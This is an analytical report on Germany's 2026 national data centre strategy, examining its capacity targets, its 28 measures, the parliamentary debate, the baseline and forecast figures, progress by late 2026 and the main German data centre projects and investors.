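# Germany's 2026 plan to double data centre capacity by 2030

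## What the strategy says and how it came about

Germany's data centre strategy (*Rechenzentrumsstrategie*), the country's first, is a policy paper that the federal cabinet adopted on 18 March 2026. The government aims to at least double Germany's data centre capacity between 2025 and 2030, and to at least quadruple the capacity for artificial intelligence (AI) and high-performance computing (HPC), the large-scale computing used for scientific simulations. The paper contains 28 measures on energy, land and technology. It is not legally binding, and many of the measures depend on parliament, the states, an independent regulator or the European Union. The Federal Ministry for Digital Affairs and State Modernisation, led by Karsten Wildberger of the Christian Democrats (CDU), is in charge of the strategy.

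### Data centres and megawatts

A data centre is a building or group of buildings full of computers that run around the clock. It needs a strong electricity supply, emergency power, cooling and fast data lines. Online banking, film streaming and chatbots all run in data centres. The computers turn almost all their electricity into heat, and removing that heat takes more electricity. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) measures a site's overhead by dividing its total electricity use by that of its computing equipment. The German average is 1.43, so for every kilowatt-hour the computing equipment uses, cooling and other overhead use another 0.43.

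Some companies and public bodies run data centres for their own use. Colocation operators rent out space, power and cooling to customers who install their own computers. Cloud companies rent out computing over the internet, on machines that they control. The largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are called hyperscalers. Colocation and cloud businesses overlap a good deal. Vantage Data Centers' *Konsultation für eine Nationale Rechenzentrumsstrategie* (2025), for example, describes a company that builds and runs campuses in Germany for hyperscalers, other cloud providers and multinationals. Because of this overlap, colocation can make up more than half of the German market while cloud services use 49 per cent of capacity.

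AI data centres use specialised chips that draw far more power per cabinet than ordinary servers. Where they should be built depends on the work they do. Training a model can happen far from users, so cheap and plentiful electricity matters most. Running the finished model for customers (inference) sometimes requires an answer within milliseconds, in which case the distance to users matters.

Both of the government's targets refer to IT connection capacity, the maximum electrical power, in megawatts (MW), that the computing equipment can draw. The opposition party Die Linke (the Left) asked whether the government had any other measure of computing capacity. The government replied in *Monitoring des Ausbaus von Rechenkapazität* (Bundesregierung, 2026) that it had chosen this one deliberately, because it has become the international norm and allows the best comparisons. The measure also suits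 grid planners, who have to provide the power. It is a crude measure of computing, because a megawatt of new chips does much more work than a megawatt of old ones.

German data centres use less power on average than their capacity allows. In 2025 they used about 21 terawatt-hours of electricity, roughly 4 per cent of the country's gross consumption. At a PUE of 1.43, the computers themselves used nearly 15 terawatt-hours, an average draw of about 1,700 MW, compared with their maximum of 2,980 MW.

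### The starting point in 2025

The Bundesregierung's *Rechenzentrumsstrategie* (2026) uses that figure of 2,980 MW as its baseline. It comes from the Borderstep Institute, which studies the market on behalf of Bitkom, the main association of the German digital industry. The government concedes in a footnote that such estimates vary with the underlying data, and calls Borderstep's the most comprehensive and therefore the most reliable. *Rechenzentren, Cloud & Edge*, a position paper from the Wirtschaftsrat, a business association close to the CDU, puts the previous year's total at 2,730 MW.

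Germany has about 2,000 data centres above 100 kW. About 100 exceed 5 MW, and these account for 48 per cent of total capacity, averaging roughly 14 MW each. These large sites have also driven the growth, with their capacity rising almost fivefold since 2010 while total capacity more than doubled.

AI and HPC together account for 15 per cent of the total, which the government rounds to just under 500 MW. Rinke and Burger (2026), reporting for Reuters, cite a Bitkom figure of 530 MW for AI data centres at the end of 2025. The consultancy Deloitte puts the figure at 1,600 MW because it counts every site that could in principle run AI. Borderstep found no large commercial data centre in Germany that served AI alone.

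Germany has the biggest data centre market in Europe by capacity and number of sites, but the market is only mid-sized relative to the country's economy, behind those of the Netherlands, Sweden and Ireland.

More than a third of the capacity is in and around Frankfurt. The cluster grew there because of the banks and DE-CIX, one of the world's largest internet exchanges, where networks hand traffic to one another. Computers near the exchange reach other networks over a short route with few intermediate nodes, which reduces delay. Each new arrival made the location more useful to the next. Frankfurt is now running short of land and grid connections, as are London and Amsterdam, and investors have begun looking to Berlin, Brandenburg and the Rhineland's lignite mining district. Poor and remote areas have only 1.4 per cent of Germany's data centres.

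### From coalition agreement to cabinet decision

The strategy began in the coalition talks between the CDU, its Bavarian sister party the CSU and the Social Democrats (SPD) in spring 2025. A negotiators' working paper from March, published online by Portal Sozialpolitik (2025), already contained much of the strategy. The parties wanted to strengthen Germany as a "lighthouse of Europe" for data centres, to make grid operators more open about their free capacity, and to win at least one AI gigafactory, a very large AI computing centre under an EU programme. A year later, the strategy repeated the lighthouse sentence almost word for word.

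In April, the CDU, CSU and SPD presented their final coalition agreement, *Verantwortung für Deutschland* (2025). Under the agreement, data centres would also receive the electricity cost relief planned for industry (dpa-AFX, 2025). The law firm Bird & Bird counted seven uses of the term "data centre" in the agreement and took this as a sign of new political interest, but noted that coalition agreements are not legally binding. The Bundestag, the federal parliament, elected Friedrich Merz chancellor on 6 May.

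Wildberger's ministry opened a public consultation on 21 August 2025. The German Datacenter Association, the sector's trade body with around 260 member companies, submitted *Positionen der GDA für eine nationale Rechenzentrumsstrategie*. State governments also took part. *Beitrag Berlins im Rahmen des Konsultationsprozesses zur Erarbeitung der Nationalen Rechenzentrumsstrategie* (Pemp, Daniel and colleagues, 2025) sets out Berlin's wish for data centres that are resilient, sovereign and compatible with city life. The ministry received more than 100 responses in total, according to *Data centre update*, a summary by the law firm Gleiss Lutz.

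The ministries then agreed on the text, and at least one promise became less specific in the process. The internet industry association eco had seen a draft from January 2026. According to eco's *Data Centre Strategy Remains Too Vague on Electricity Prices and Energy Efficiency* (2026), that draft would have tied future efficiency limits to a data centre's design PUE instead of its PUE in operation. The adopted version promises only "more pragmatic" requirements.

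On Tuesday 17 March 2026 Wildberger presented the plan with the economics minister, Katherina Reiche, also of the CDU. He told the press that Germany could not keep pace in the global AI race without a massive increase in capacity (Hürriyet Daily News, *Germany vows to double data center capacity by 2030*). The cabinet adopted the strategy the next day. In *Rechenzentrumsstrategie*, a letter to the coalition's members of parliament dated the same day, Wildberger (2026) presented it as fulfilling the coalition agreement.

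### The debate in the Bundestag

The Bundestag discussed the paper for about an hour on 16 April. Carolin Wagner of the SPD reminded members that they were not debating a bill. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Stenografischer Bericht* (2026) records the speeches verbatim.

Wildberger put the doubled capacity at "over 6 gigawatts" (6,000 MW) and said the purpose of the expansion was digital sovereignty, meaning the ability to use digital technology without depending on suppliers whom others can control. Marvin Schulz (CDU/CSU) compared reliance on foreign computing with Germany's former reliance on Russian gas. He contrasted a new AI site in Bavaria, which holds 10,000 Nvidia chips, with one under construction in Texas that will hold 500,000. The Social Democrats supported the strategy with more reservations. Johannes Schätzl argued that Germany could not win through size alone and should build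 on its industrial data. Wagner wanted a clearer account of what the new capacity was for and warned against expansion for its own sake.

Rebecca Lenhard of the Greens pressed this point hardest. She had asked the government in writing how it arrived at a fourfold increase for AI, and learned that the number was not based on any analysis of demand. The strategy largely supports her criticism. In it, the government cites several market forecasts, notes that some came without detailed assumptions, and writes that future demand for AI computing remains unclear. The lack of a demand analysis matters because training, inference and scientific computing need different buildings in different places.

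Her colleague Anna Lührmann accused the government of greenwashing. She said it praised sustainability in the strategy while preparing to relax the Energy Efficiency Act, which sets efficiency, renewable power and waste heat requirements for data centres. Sonja Lemke of the Left had earlier raised the same contradiction with Wildberger. He replied that Germany already had the most energy-efficient data centres in the world, but he did not address the draft amendment.

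The far-right Alternative für Deutschland (AfD) criticised the strategy from the other side. Operators must cover all their electricity use from renewable sources from 2027, but only on an annual balance sheet. The AfD's Robin Jünger objected that a server cannot run on certificates and called for nuclear power. His party colleague Alexander Arpaschi found the measures on land quite workable. The coalition, the Greens and the AfD disagreed only about how to build the data centres. Lemke alone rejected the expansion itself, arguing that data centres crowd other businesses off the grid and bring host towns neither jobs nor tax revenue.

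### What the 28 measures commit the government to

The government has grouped the measures into three fields: 10 on energy and sustainability, 6 on sites and land, and 12 on technology and sovereignty. Their verbs differ widely in how firm a commitment they express, although Wildberger calls all the measures concrete. Sorting them by verb is therefore more informative than sorting by field. Some measures contain several promises and appear below under the main one, so another reader might classify two or three of them differently.

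| What the government undertakes to do | Measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Change a law | 1 | Make fibre-optic construction easier in the next amendment of the Telecommunications Act |
| Submit a proposal | 3 | Propose changes to the Energy Efficiency Act in 2026 |
| Examine something | 2 | Consider a special rule for dividing trade tax between municipalities |
| Write a concept or guidance | 2 | Develop a concept for priority areas for data centres |
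| Hold a dialogue | 3 | Bring data centre operators and energy companies together on renewable supply |
| Lobby Brussels | 5 | Ask the European Commission to admit data centres to a scheme that offsets carbon costs in electricity prices |
| Urge others in Germany to act | 3 | Call on grid operators to draw up common technical rules for connections |
| Fund, buy or continue something itself | 9 | Tender for a sovereign cloud platform for AI in public administration |

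Eight of the nine measures in the last row belong to technology and sovereignty. They mostly concern research computing, European technology projects and the state's own use of the cloud. The government mostly promises proposals, studies, talks and appeals on grid connections, electricity prices, land and permits, which decide whether a private company builds a data centre in Germany. The main exception is that the government will continue to pay the costs of renewable energy support and part of the cost of the transmission grid, which lowers bills for all electricity users.

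Even the single entry in the first row is tentative, because the simplifications only "should" come with the next amendment, for which the text gives no date.

### Deadlines, monitoring and money

The government intends to start all 28 measures within twelve months, by March 2027, and to complete them in that time "as far as possible and appropriate". It has set no consequences for missing the date. It plans to publish an updated list each year, with a report on progress and any new measures that are ready to be carried out within another twelve months. The digital ministry monitors implementation.

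In an answer in July 2026, the federal government said the yearly report would cover the status of each measure and its expected effect. To give the measures time to work, the government will not check whether capacity is growing towards the targets until the end of the legislative term in early 2029, less than a year before 2030 begins. In the same answer, it said it has no complete list of data centres planned or under construction, because most are private projects and companies disclose some of the details only in confidence.

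The last paragraph of the strategy makes any measure that requires additional federal spending subject to financing, which parliament decides on in the ordinary budget procedure. The cabinet's decision therefore released no new money. As of July there was no federal subsidy programme for building private data centres, and no company had received such support since the government took office. The closest equivalent was a European project for distributed computing, with at most €5 million available in 2026 and €80 million provisionally planned for 2027. The government had also promised to buy computing time from a German AI gigafactory if a German bid succeeded.

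### Who decides what

Much of the strategy's wording is cautious because of the division of powers. The federal government can bring energy and tax bills before parliament, spend its own budget and choose the cloud services of its own authorities. But the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator, sets the system of grid charges, which make up a large part of the electricity price. The strategy therefore contains only the wish that the regulator "should" take data centres into account.

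State authorities and municipalities handle most planning and building permits. They apply the law, including federal law, to each project, and the government describes them as "primarily responsible" for where data centres go. A town council has to adopt the local development plan, and it can refuse. In the April debate, Lars Haise of the AfD accused SPD and Green councillors in Groß-Gerau, south of Frankfurt, of obstructing a €2.5 billion data centre.

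The EU makes several of the remaining decisions. Its state aid rules determine which industries a member state may compensate for high electricity costs. EuroHPC, a joint undertaking of the EU, European states and industry, selects the sites of up to five AI gigafactories. A planned EU law, the Cloud and AI Development Act, is to set the criteria for a sovereign cloud service, and Germany is one of 27 member states with a say in it.

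Wildberger assured the coalition's members of parliament that politicians would suggest land but private investors would make the final decision on where to build.

### First verdicts

Industry welcomed the targets but found the rest of the strategy lacking in substance. In a statement on the day of the cabinet decision, Bitkom (2026) called the strategy an important signal but not a great breakthrough. The association's president, Ralf Wintergerst, credited the coalition with doing what no earlier government had done, but said the text was too often vague and full of general declarations of intent. He compared Germany with the United States, which had about 48,000 MW of data centre capacity in 2024, some 16 times the German figure. The ten largest American sites together have as much capacity as all of Germany's roughly 2,000 data centres.

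eco judged along similar lines. It praised the plans for faster grid connections and for giving host towns a larger share of trade tax, and missed any firm commitment on electricity prices. It also objected to the Blue Angel, a voluntary German environmental label that the government had suggested as a first model for EU efficiency standards; few data centres have adopted it, and eco considers its criteria too rigid. Both associations speak for companies that would gain from cheaper power and lighter rules, so "too vague" in their statements partly means "too few concessions". The count of verbs above supports them on the narrower point that the government had left most of the work for later.

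Transmission grid operators had already begun to reform how they award connections. The law firm Gleiss Lutz, writing for investors, saw too little coordination between that reform and the strategy. It also left open whether and when the measures would lead to changes in the law.

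## What doubling and quadrupling mean in megawatts

Doubling Germany's data centre capacity from 2,980 MW in 2025 to 5,960 MW in 2030 requires growth of 14.9 per cent a year. Quadrupling AI and HPC capacity from roughly 500 MW to about 2,000 MW over the same period requires growth of 32 per cent a year.

German capacity has grown much more slowly until now. Rohleder's presentation for Bitkom, *Rechenzentren in Deutschland* (2025), puts total capacity at 1,140 MW in 2010 and 2,210 MW in 2020. On these figures, the last doubling took about twelve years, and growth between 2020 and 2025 averaged 6.2 per cent a year. AI and HPC capacity rose from 300 to 530 MW in the same five years, or 12 per cent a year. Total capacity grew by 250 MW in 2025. To double by 2030, it would have to grow by an average of almost 600 MW a year, and any capacity that closes would also have to be replaced. At a steady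 growth rate of 14.9 per cent a year, annual additions would rise from about 440 MW in 2026 to about 770 MW in 2030.

The 2,980 MW include about 800 MW, or 27 per cent, in single racks and small server rooms below 100 kW, which Bitkom does not regard as data centres. This capacity is growing only slightly. If it stayed at 800 MW, doubling the total would require the actual data centres to grow from about 2,180 to 5,160 MW, a factor of 2.4 or nearly 19 per cent a year. If the government left the small installations out of both years, the data centres would only have to reach 4,360 MW.

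### The forecast behind the targets

Borderstep calculated the baseline with a model described in Bitkom's *Rechenzentren in Deutschland* (2025). The model sorts data centres into size classes and specifies the typical equipment of each class, including server types and ages, storage, cooling and backup power. Borderstep updates the model every year and buys market data on server sales and IT investment. To divide the total among the German states, it also uses a database of 600 data centres, which account for 60 per cent of capacity. The rest belongs mostly to companies and authorities that run their own computers and publish almost nothing about them. An error of several per cent in the total would not be surprising.

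Borderstep expected about 5,000 MW in 2030 (Rohleder gives 5,040 MW), with about 40 per cent serving AI and HPC. The government cites this forecast in the strategy. Its AI target is almost the same, and its overall target is 920 MW higher.

| IT connection capacity in MW | Total | AI and HPC | All other computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, Borderstep's estimate | 2,980 | 530 | 2,450 |
| 2030, Borderstep's forecast | 5,040 | 2,020 | 3,020 |
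| 2030, government targets | 5,960 | 2,000 | 3,960 |

If AI and HPC capacity only reaches its target, all other computing has to grow by 62 per cent to meet the overall target, rather than the 23 per cent Borderstep expected. If other computing grows as Borderstep expected, AI and HPC capacity must reach 2,940 MW, five and a half times the 2025 figure. That would be consistent with the government's aim to "at least" quadruple AI capacity.

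The forecast growth also depends on the base year. When Bitkom published the study on 10 November 2025, four months before the cabinet decision, it announced that German capacity would nearly double between 2024 and 2030. Rohleder's presentation that day showed AI data centres growing fourfold. The government may well have taken its doubling and quadrupling from these figures, but it counts from 2025, and the forecast growth from that year is only 69 per cent.

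A target that matches the forecast is of little use for judging a policy. If Germany has 2,000 MW of AI and HPC capacity in 2030, nobody will be able to separate the effect of the 28 measures from the growth Borderstep had expected without them. Bitkom nevertheless called the expansion targets right and necessary, and that view has some merit because the forecast was far from certain. Borderstep warned that scarce grid connections, unclear rules and slow permits could hold growth back. It also had difficulty predicting how much the hyperscalers would invest in Germany, given the state of world politics. More than a third of the growth it expected was in edge data centres, which are located close to users. It forecast that their capacity would rise from 240 to 1,010 MW. If the forecast came true, a government that had removed some of the obstacles could fairly claim part of the credit. The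 target also gives grid operators and state planners a figure to use in their planning.

The overall target is a better test, because the market was not expected to reach it without help. The gap is not large by industry standards. Developers had publicly announced nearly 5,500 MW of projects by autumn 2025, and Borderstep had already assumed that some of them would not be built. One project alone, at Dummerstorf near Rostock, would have about 1,000 MW.

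### What counts as AI capacity

Even Borderstep's figures leave the starting point for AI somewhat uncertain. AI's 15 per cent share comes to 447 MW, but Rohleder gives the same share alongside a figure of 530 MW, which would be nearly 18 per cent. The government's rounded figure lies between the two, and Deloitte's broader count of AI-capable sites is far above both.

| Starting point for AI in 2025 | MW | Four times that |
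|---|---|---|
| 15 per cent of Borderstep's total | 447 | 1,788 |
| The government's rounded figure | 500 | 2,000 |
| Rohleder's figure | 530 | 2,120 |
| Deloitte's AI-capable sites | 1,600 | 6,400 |

Borderstep's forecast of 2,020 MW would meet the target on the first two lines and miss it by 100 MW on the third. On Deloitte's definition the target would make no sense, because AI alone would need more power than the government wants for all data centres.

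The bigger risk is mixing two definitions. The federal government's strategy gives the 2025 share for data centres that operators use for AI and HPC, but the 2030 forecast it cites covers data centres that operators *can* use for this purpose. Comparing use in 2025 with capability in 2030 would make the target almost trivial, since Germany already had 1,600 of the necessary 2,000 MW before the cabinet adopted the strategy. New buildings would make it easier still. Outside research, German data centres rely almost entirely on air cooling, which suits powerful AI systems only to a limited extent, but developers now often design new sites for both air and liquid cooling. A new hall full of ordinary office servers could therefore count as AI-capable.

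The target also varies within the text. The target in the introduction is to quadruple capacity for AI and HPC, but the chapter on goals mentions only AI. The baseline of about 500 MW covers both AI and HPC.

Borderstep assumes that hyperscalers are installing AI systems in their German data centres but has no data on how many. The largest commercial AI data centre it knew of in 2025 belonged to the German company Aleph Alpha and had 512 GPUs, the processors that do most AI computing. The research supercomputer JUPITER in Jülich was to have about 24,000. The official AI figure could rise if hyperscalers disclosed any AI systems they have already installed.

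Forecasts differ even more than estimates of present capacity. KIRA, another source the government cites, gives scenarios for AI data centre capacity in 2028 that range from 800 to 5,900 MW, depending on how ambitious Germany is. The range therefore partly reflects political choices. If capacity grew by a steady 32 per cent a year to meet the government's target, it would reach about 1,150 MW in 2028, near the bottom of KIRA's range. KIRA also puts *demand* for AI computing at 4,200 MW in that year, and Deloitte estimates that demand could triple from 1,600 MW in 2025 to 4,800 MW in 2030.

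Deloitte and Borderstep count different machines, so their figures can't be soundly compared, either in megawatts or by growth rate. In megawatts, the 2,000 MW target would cover less than half of the 4,800 MW that Deloitte forecasts Germany will need. By growth rate, supply would quadruple while demand only triples. The government writes that the forecasts differ "in detail" but all prove a great need for expansion. However, they differ by a factor of seven, which is a large enough difference to leave open whether 2,000 MW would be too little, enough or too much.

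It is also unclear which data source the German government will use to measure progress, since it named none when it answered Die Linke's question about this in July. Borderstep's annual study is the obvious choice because it supplied the baseline. If the government switches to another source in 2029, it will also have to recalculate the 2025 figure.

### Megawatts and computing power

The government uses several terms for what it wants to double. It refers to data centre capacity in the strategy's introduction, then to computing capacity and later IT connection capacity in the chapter on goals. Only IT connection capacity is a quantity of electrical power. Computing capacity would ordinarily mean how many calculations the machines can do, which is much easier to double than electrical power.

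Borderstep cites research that found standard servers became 26 per cent more energy-efficient each year between 2017 and 2022. Over five years, that multiplies the work done per kilowatt-hour by 3.2. If the trend held and owners replaced all their old machines, doubling the megawatts would raise the amount of computing about sixfold, and doubling the amount of computing would take no extra megawatts. Börse Online, carrying a dpa-AFX report on Bitkom's 2026 figures, similarly puts modern servers at up to three times the efficiency of systems from 2021. Replacing old machines takes years, so the real gain across the country will be smaller than this. But doubling megawatts is clearly a more demanding target than doubling computing.

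Capacity in megawatts is less informative about AI, because a megawatt of old chips counts the same as a megawatt of new ones, and the figure doesn't rise when operators get more work out of the power they have.

Data centres also draw less power on average than their installed capacity. Part of this gap is unavoidable because operators need reserves for peaks. Another part comes from colocation, where customers reserve power and then fill their racks over months or years. The government acknowledges in the strategy that colocation operators have limited influence on how much of the reserved power their customers use.

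The property consultancy CBRE found 3 per cent of the Frankfurt region's data centre space unrented in 2025, and its competitor Cushman & Wakefield found less than 1 per cent. Rented space can still contain few computers, so these low vacancy rates do not show how much capacity is in use. Borderstep lists the speed at which customers fill new capacity among the uncertainties in its forecast.

### Progress by November 2026

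Bitkom presented the next Borderstep study on 3 November 2026, alongside the German government's Digital Summit. Bitkom's *KI-Boom treibt Rechenzentren in Deutschland* (2026) reports in its headline a boom in Germany and a growing American and Chinese lead. According to Börse Online, capacity for AI and high-performance computing has reached 670 MW, about 20 per cent of the total.

Dividing AI capacity by its 20 per cent share gives a total of roughly 3,350 MW. Because the 20 per cent is rounded, the total could be anywhere from 3,270 to 3,440 MW. The range could be wider still, because Bitkom's published AI share for 2025 was almost three percentage points below the share its own megawatt figures imply.

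On the central estimate, capacity has grown by about 370 MW since 2025, or 12.4 per cent. This is faster than the previous year's 9 per cent but slower than the 14.9 per cent a year needed from 2025 to double capacity by 2030. Meeting the target now requires growth of 15.5 per cent a year, or about 650 MW a year on average. If capacity is at the top of the estimated range, 3,440 MW, Germany is just on schedule.

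Whether AI capacity grew fast enough in the first year to be on course to quadruple by 2030 depends on the baseline. Measured from Borderstep's 530 MW, it grew by 26 per cent, which is too slow, and it must now grow by 33 per cent a year to reach the target. Measured from the government's rounded figure of 500 MW, it grew by 34 per cent, slightly ahead of schedule, and it must now grow by 31 per cent a year.

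Very little of this growth can be due to the strategy, because large data centres take years to plan and build. Nearly all of those that opened in 2026 must already have been under way when the cabinet met in March.

The new study also includes a forecast for 2035. Borderstep now expects 5,300 MW for AI and HPC that year, 55 per cent of the total, which implies about 9,600 MW overall. Reaching that total from 3,350 MW requires growth of 12.5 per cent a year. At that rate, Germany would have about 5,400 MW in 2030 and would complete the doubling in 2031, a year late. AI and HPC capacity would be about 1,700 MW in 2030, some 300 MW below the target.

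Growth is rarely that even, and a few large AI sites opening early would change the figures for 2030. Bitkom's electricity forecast provides a rough check on the total. It expects data centres to use 35 to 38 billion kilowatt-hours in 2030, up from 23 billion in 2026. If capacity rises in step with consumption, that corresponds to between 5,100 and 5,500 MW. The figure could be somewhat higher, because more efficient cooling would let the same electricity run more computers. Both calculations still put the total above Borderstep's forecast of a year earlier and roughly 400 to 900 MW below the government's target.

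### Keeping pace with the United States and China

The strategy aims for Germany to be permanently among the world's most important data centre locations, measured by connection capacity. This is a milder aim than Wildberger's talk of a global AI race suggests, because Germany could achieve it even if the leading countries increased their lead.

According to a Bitkom comparison based on Borderstep's 2024 study, capacity in 2024 was 48 gigawatts (GW) in the United States, 38 GW in China and 2.7 GW in Germany. Borderstep expected capacity in 2030 to be 95 GW in the United States, or growth of about 12 per cent a year, and 64 GW in China, or about 9 per cent a year.

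On these numbers, Germany would keep pace with the United States and China in relative terms if it met its target. American capacity would go from about 18 times Germany's to 16 times, and Chinese capacity from 14 times to 11. To hold its 2024 ratio to the United States, Germany would need 5,400 MW in 2030, which is more than Borderstep forecast in 2025 but less than the government's target. In absolute terms, the United States would still grow far more, adding nearly 8 GW a year, more than two and a half times Germany's total capacity in 2025.

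But the American forecast is probably too low. CBRE found that capacity in four large American markets, including Northern Virginia and Phoenix, grew by 43 per cent in the year to early 2025. Frankfurt grew by 13.7 per cent over the same period, the fastest of the four big European markets. The government's strategy cites dena, the German Energy Agency, which expects data centre markets to grow by 22 per cent a year. If American capacity grew at that rate from 2024, Germany would need about 9 GW in 2030 to keep the same ratio to American capacity, about 50 per cent more than its target.

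Germany's share of the world's servers fell from 3.5 per cent in 2015 to 2.5 per cent in 2024, when it had 2.4 million. The country is further behind in AI than in computing as a whole. Rohleder compared the 24,000 GPUs planned for JUPITER with the 1.3 million that the American company Meta planned to have by the end of 2025.

The 2026 study projects that by 2035 American capacity will be four times Europe's and Chinese capacity almost two and a half times, according to *USA und China bauen viel mehr Rechenzentren als Europa*, a report by Belgium's German-language broadcaster BRF. In 2024 the United States had three times Europe's 16 GW and China 2.4 times. Borderstep therefore expects the United States to widen its relative lead over Europe, while China's hardly changes. Germany remains first in Europe, ahead of the United Kingdom.

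The Roland Berger press release *KI treibt weltweite Rechenzentrumskapazität bis 2035 auf das Vierfache* also forecasts a falling share for Europe, with world capacity rising to as much as 340 GW by 2035. Germany's implied 9.6 GW would be less than 3 per cent of that total. The comparison is only approximate, because the forecast fourfold increase to 340 GW implies a starting point of about 85 GW, and Borderstep counted 102 GW in the United States, China and Europe alone in 2024.

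## The data centres being built and who is building them

Private companies are investing a record €23.5 billion in German data centres in 2026, 57 per cent more than the year before, as Börse Online reported in November. The federal government has no subsidy programme for data centres, so its targets depend on private investment.

### What the €23.5 billion buys

Most of the total goes on IT hardware, such as servers and storage. The rest goes on buildings and their technical equipment, including energy and air conditioning technology (Kerkmann, 2025, *Billions for new data centres*). For 2025, Bitkom put hardware spending at €12 billion and spending on buildings and their equipment at €3.5 billion. *Deep Dive Rechenzentren*, Hintemann's slides on the Borderstep study, gives €3.3 billion for buildings and their equipment.

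An increase of 57 per cent to €23.5 billion implies about €15 billion for 2025, slightly less than either version of the earlier estimate. The increase is 52 per cent when measured against the €15.5 billion that Bitkom originally announced.

More than three quarters of the money spent in 2025 went on hardware. Some of that hardware replaced old machines in existing halls and added no capacity. If the split is similar in 2026, construction and technical equipment will account for a little over €5 billion of the record sum.

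Operators spent €13 to €14 million on buildings and technical equipment for each of the 250 MW that Germany added in 2025. This figure is rough because some of the money went into renovation and sites that will open later. At that rate, the roughly 2,600 MW still needed to meet the 2030 target would cost about €35 billion, excluding servers. Spread over four years, that is almost €9 billion a year, about two thirds more than estimated spending for 2026.

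Almost all recent growth has come from the cloud. According to Bitkom, cloud capacity rose from 710 MW in 2020 to 1,450 MW in 2025, while traditional data centre capacity fell from 1,460 to 1,290 MW. Borderstep expected cloud capacity to reach 2,670 MW in 2030, an increase that would account for well over half of all growth. The overall target therefore depends most on cloud companies and the colocation operators that rent halls to them.

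### The Schwarz Group in Lübbenau

The largest German-owned project belongs to the Schwarz Group, the retailer that owns the supermarket chains Lidl and Kaufland. Its digital division, Schwarz Digits, broke ground in November 2025 in Lübbenau, a town in Brandenburg between Berlin and Cottbus. The group said it would invest €11 billion and that the site would have an initial power connection of 200 MW and room for up to 100,000 AI chips. Euronews' *Brandenburg* (2026) repeated the €11 billion figure in August and ranked the site among the largest in Europe.

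Schwarz Digits is building a data centre on the site of a former lignite power station, which has a suitable power connection, according to heise online's *Data centers*. The centre is due to start operating at the end of 2027, a date that Rhein-Zeitung's *Digitalgipfel* (2026) still gave in early November 2026.

Lübbenau will probably add less than 200 MW to the official figures, because the site's connection also has to supply its cooling. With an overhead of 20 per cent of the computers' load, about 167 MW would remain for the computers.

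Lübbenau costs €55 million per megawatt, about four times the average for buildings and technical equipment, probably because most of the €11 billion will go to chips and servers. If the sum also covers later stages beyond the first 200 MW, the cost per megawatt is lower. At Lübbenau's rate, the 1,330 MW still needed to meet the AI target would cost about €73 billion, or €18 billion a year until 2030, compared with €23.5 billion of investment in all German data centres in 2026.

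### Deutsche Telekom in Munich

Deutsche Telekom's AI data centre in Munich opened in February 2026 with about 10,000 chips from the American chipmaker Nvidia. The two companies had announced the €1 billion project in November 2025. Telekom could move quickly because it reused an existing building, where it installed the server cabinets in a former bank vault, heise online reported.

An AI chip and its share of the server around it need roughly 1 to 2 kW, so 10,000 chips need about 10 to 20 MW. That is at most a seventh of the 140 MW by which German AI and HPC capacity grew between the 2025 and 2026 studies. Most of the growth must have come from less visible installations, presumably including AI servers in cloud companies' data centres.

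Telekom advertised the site as raising Germany's AI computing power by about 50 per cent. This is hard to reconcile with Borderstep's baseline of 530 MW, to which the site adds 2 to 4 per cent. A 50 per cent increase would mean that Germany previously had the equivalent of only 20,000 of the site's chips, fewer than the JUPITER research supercomputer alone was due to have. Newer chips do more work per megawatt, but that can explain only part of the gap.

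### Google, Amazon and Microsoft

Google announced in November 2025 that it would invest €5.5 billion in Germany from 2026 to 2029. The programme includes a new data centre in Dietzenbach, south-east of Frankfurt, further expansion of Google's existing site in nearby Hanau, and offices. Google did not give the planned capacity in megawatts. The programme averages just under €1.4 billion a year, equal to about 6 per cent of the investment in German data centres in 2026.

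In 2024 Amazon promised to spend €8.8 billion by 2026 on its established cloud region around Frankfurt, and €7.8 billion by 2040 on a "European Sovereign Cloud" in Brandenburg, which it runs separately from its other cloud regions. Amazon is spending the first sum within about three years and the second over about sixteen, or less than €500 million a year. The Brandenburg service opened in January 2026. It is disputed whether an American owner can offer a sovereign service.

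Microsoft, which announced €3.2 billion for Germany in February 2024, chose the Rhineland's lignite district for new sites alongside its expansion in Frankfurt.

American companies are behind many German projects, according to Euronews' *Deutschlands Rechenzentren* (2026). Their share is probably larger than a list of owners suggests, because a hyperscaler can rent an entire building from a colocation operator, whose name then appears on the planning documents. Adding the companies' programmes together therefore risks counting the same hall twice, once in the operator's construction budget and again in the hyperscaler's German investment.

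### Colocation campuses in Wustermark and Hanau

One of the biggest colocation campuses in Germany is in Wustermark, just west of Berlin. Virtus, a British operator with a Singaporean parent company, announced it in 2023 with a planned capacity of 300 MW and a cost of about €3 billion. Wustermark has a major high-voltage substation and enough open land around it for several large buildings. Virtus planned to open the first in 2026 and add the rest in stages.

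The cost works out at €10 million per megawatt, less than a fifth of the figure for Lübbenau. Virtus pays only for the buildings, power supply and cooling, because its tenants bring their own computers. It also takes a different risk, since an empty hall earns nothing but remains usable for decades, whereas AI chips lose much of their value within a few years.

In the Frankfurt region, the French operator Data4 chose a former American barracks in Hanau for a 180 MW campus. In 2023 it announced an investment of about €1 billion, with eight buildings planned. Like Telekom's bank vault, the site had already been built on, and open land is scarce in the region.

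### Why growth is moving to Brandenburg

In November 2026 Bitkom ranked Hesse, the state that contains Frankfurt, as Germany's leading data centre location and called Brandenburg the "shooting star". The data centres in Lübbenau and Wustermark are much of the reason for that label. Together they would have 500 MW, about half the Frankfurt cluster's current capacity.

Frankfurt is short of land and grid capacity because the DE-CIX internet exchange drew data centre operators who competed for the same commercial sites and substations. A large campus can need as much power as a town, and the grid operator can only supply it after building new lines and transformers. Housing and office developers and logistics companies also want the land, and the city has confined new data centres to certain commercial areas.

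Brandenburg has more open land and, in its old industrial districts, power lines that once carried electricity from lignite plants. heise online reports that the Rhineland and Lusatia, the mining region around Cottbus, also have little competition for land and high-voltage infrastructure already in place. Brandenburg is also next to Berlin, so a data centre in Wustermark can serve the city's 3.7 million inhabitants, start-ups and federal ministries with very little delay.

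Distance from Frankfurt can be an advantage. Banks, authorities and cloud companies keep copies of important data at a second site so that one flood or power failure can't destroy both. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security recommends about 200 kilometres between the two sites, and Berlin is more than 400 kilometres from Frankfurt.

AI strengthens the shift away from Frankfurt, since companies can train models far from users and internet exchanges. But to enlarge an existing cloud region, a company has to build nearby, because the region's data centres must be close enough together to keep their data synchronised almost instantly. This helps to explain why Amazon and Google are still investing billions around Frankfurt.

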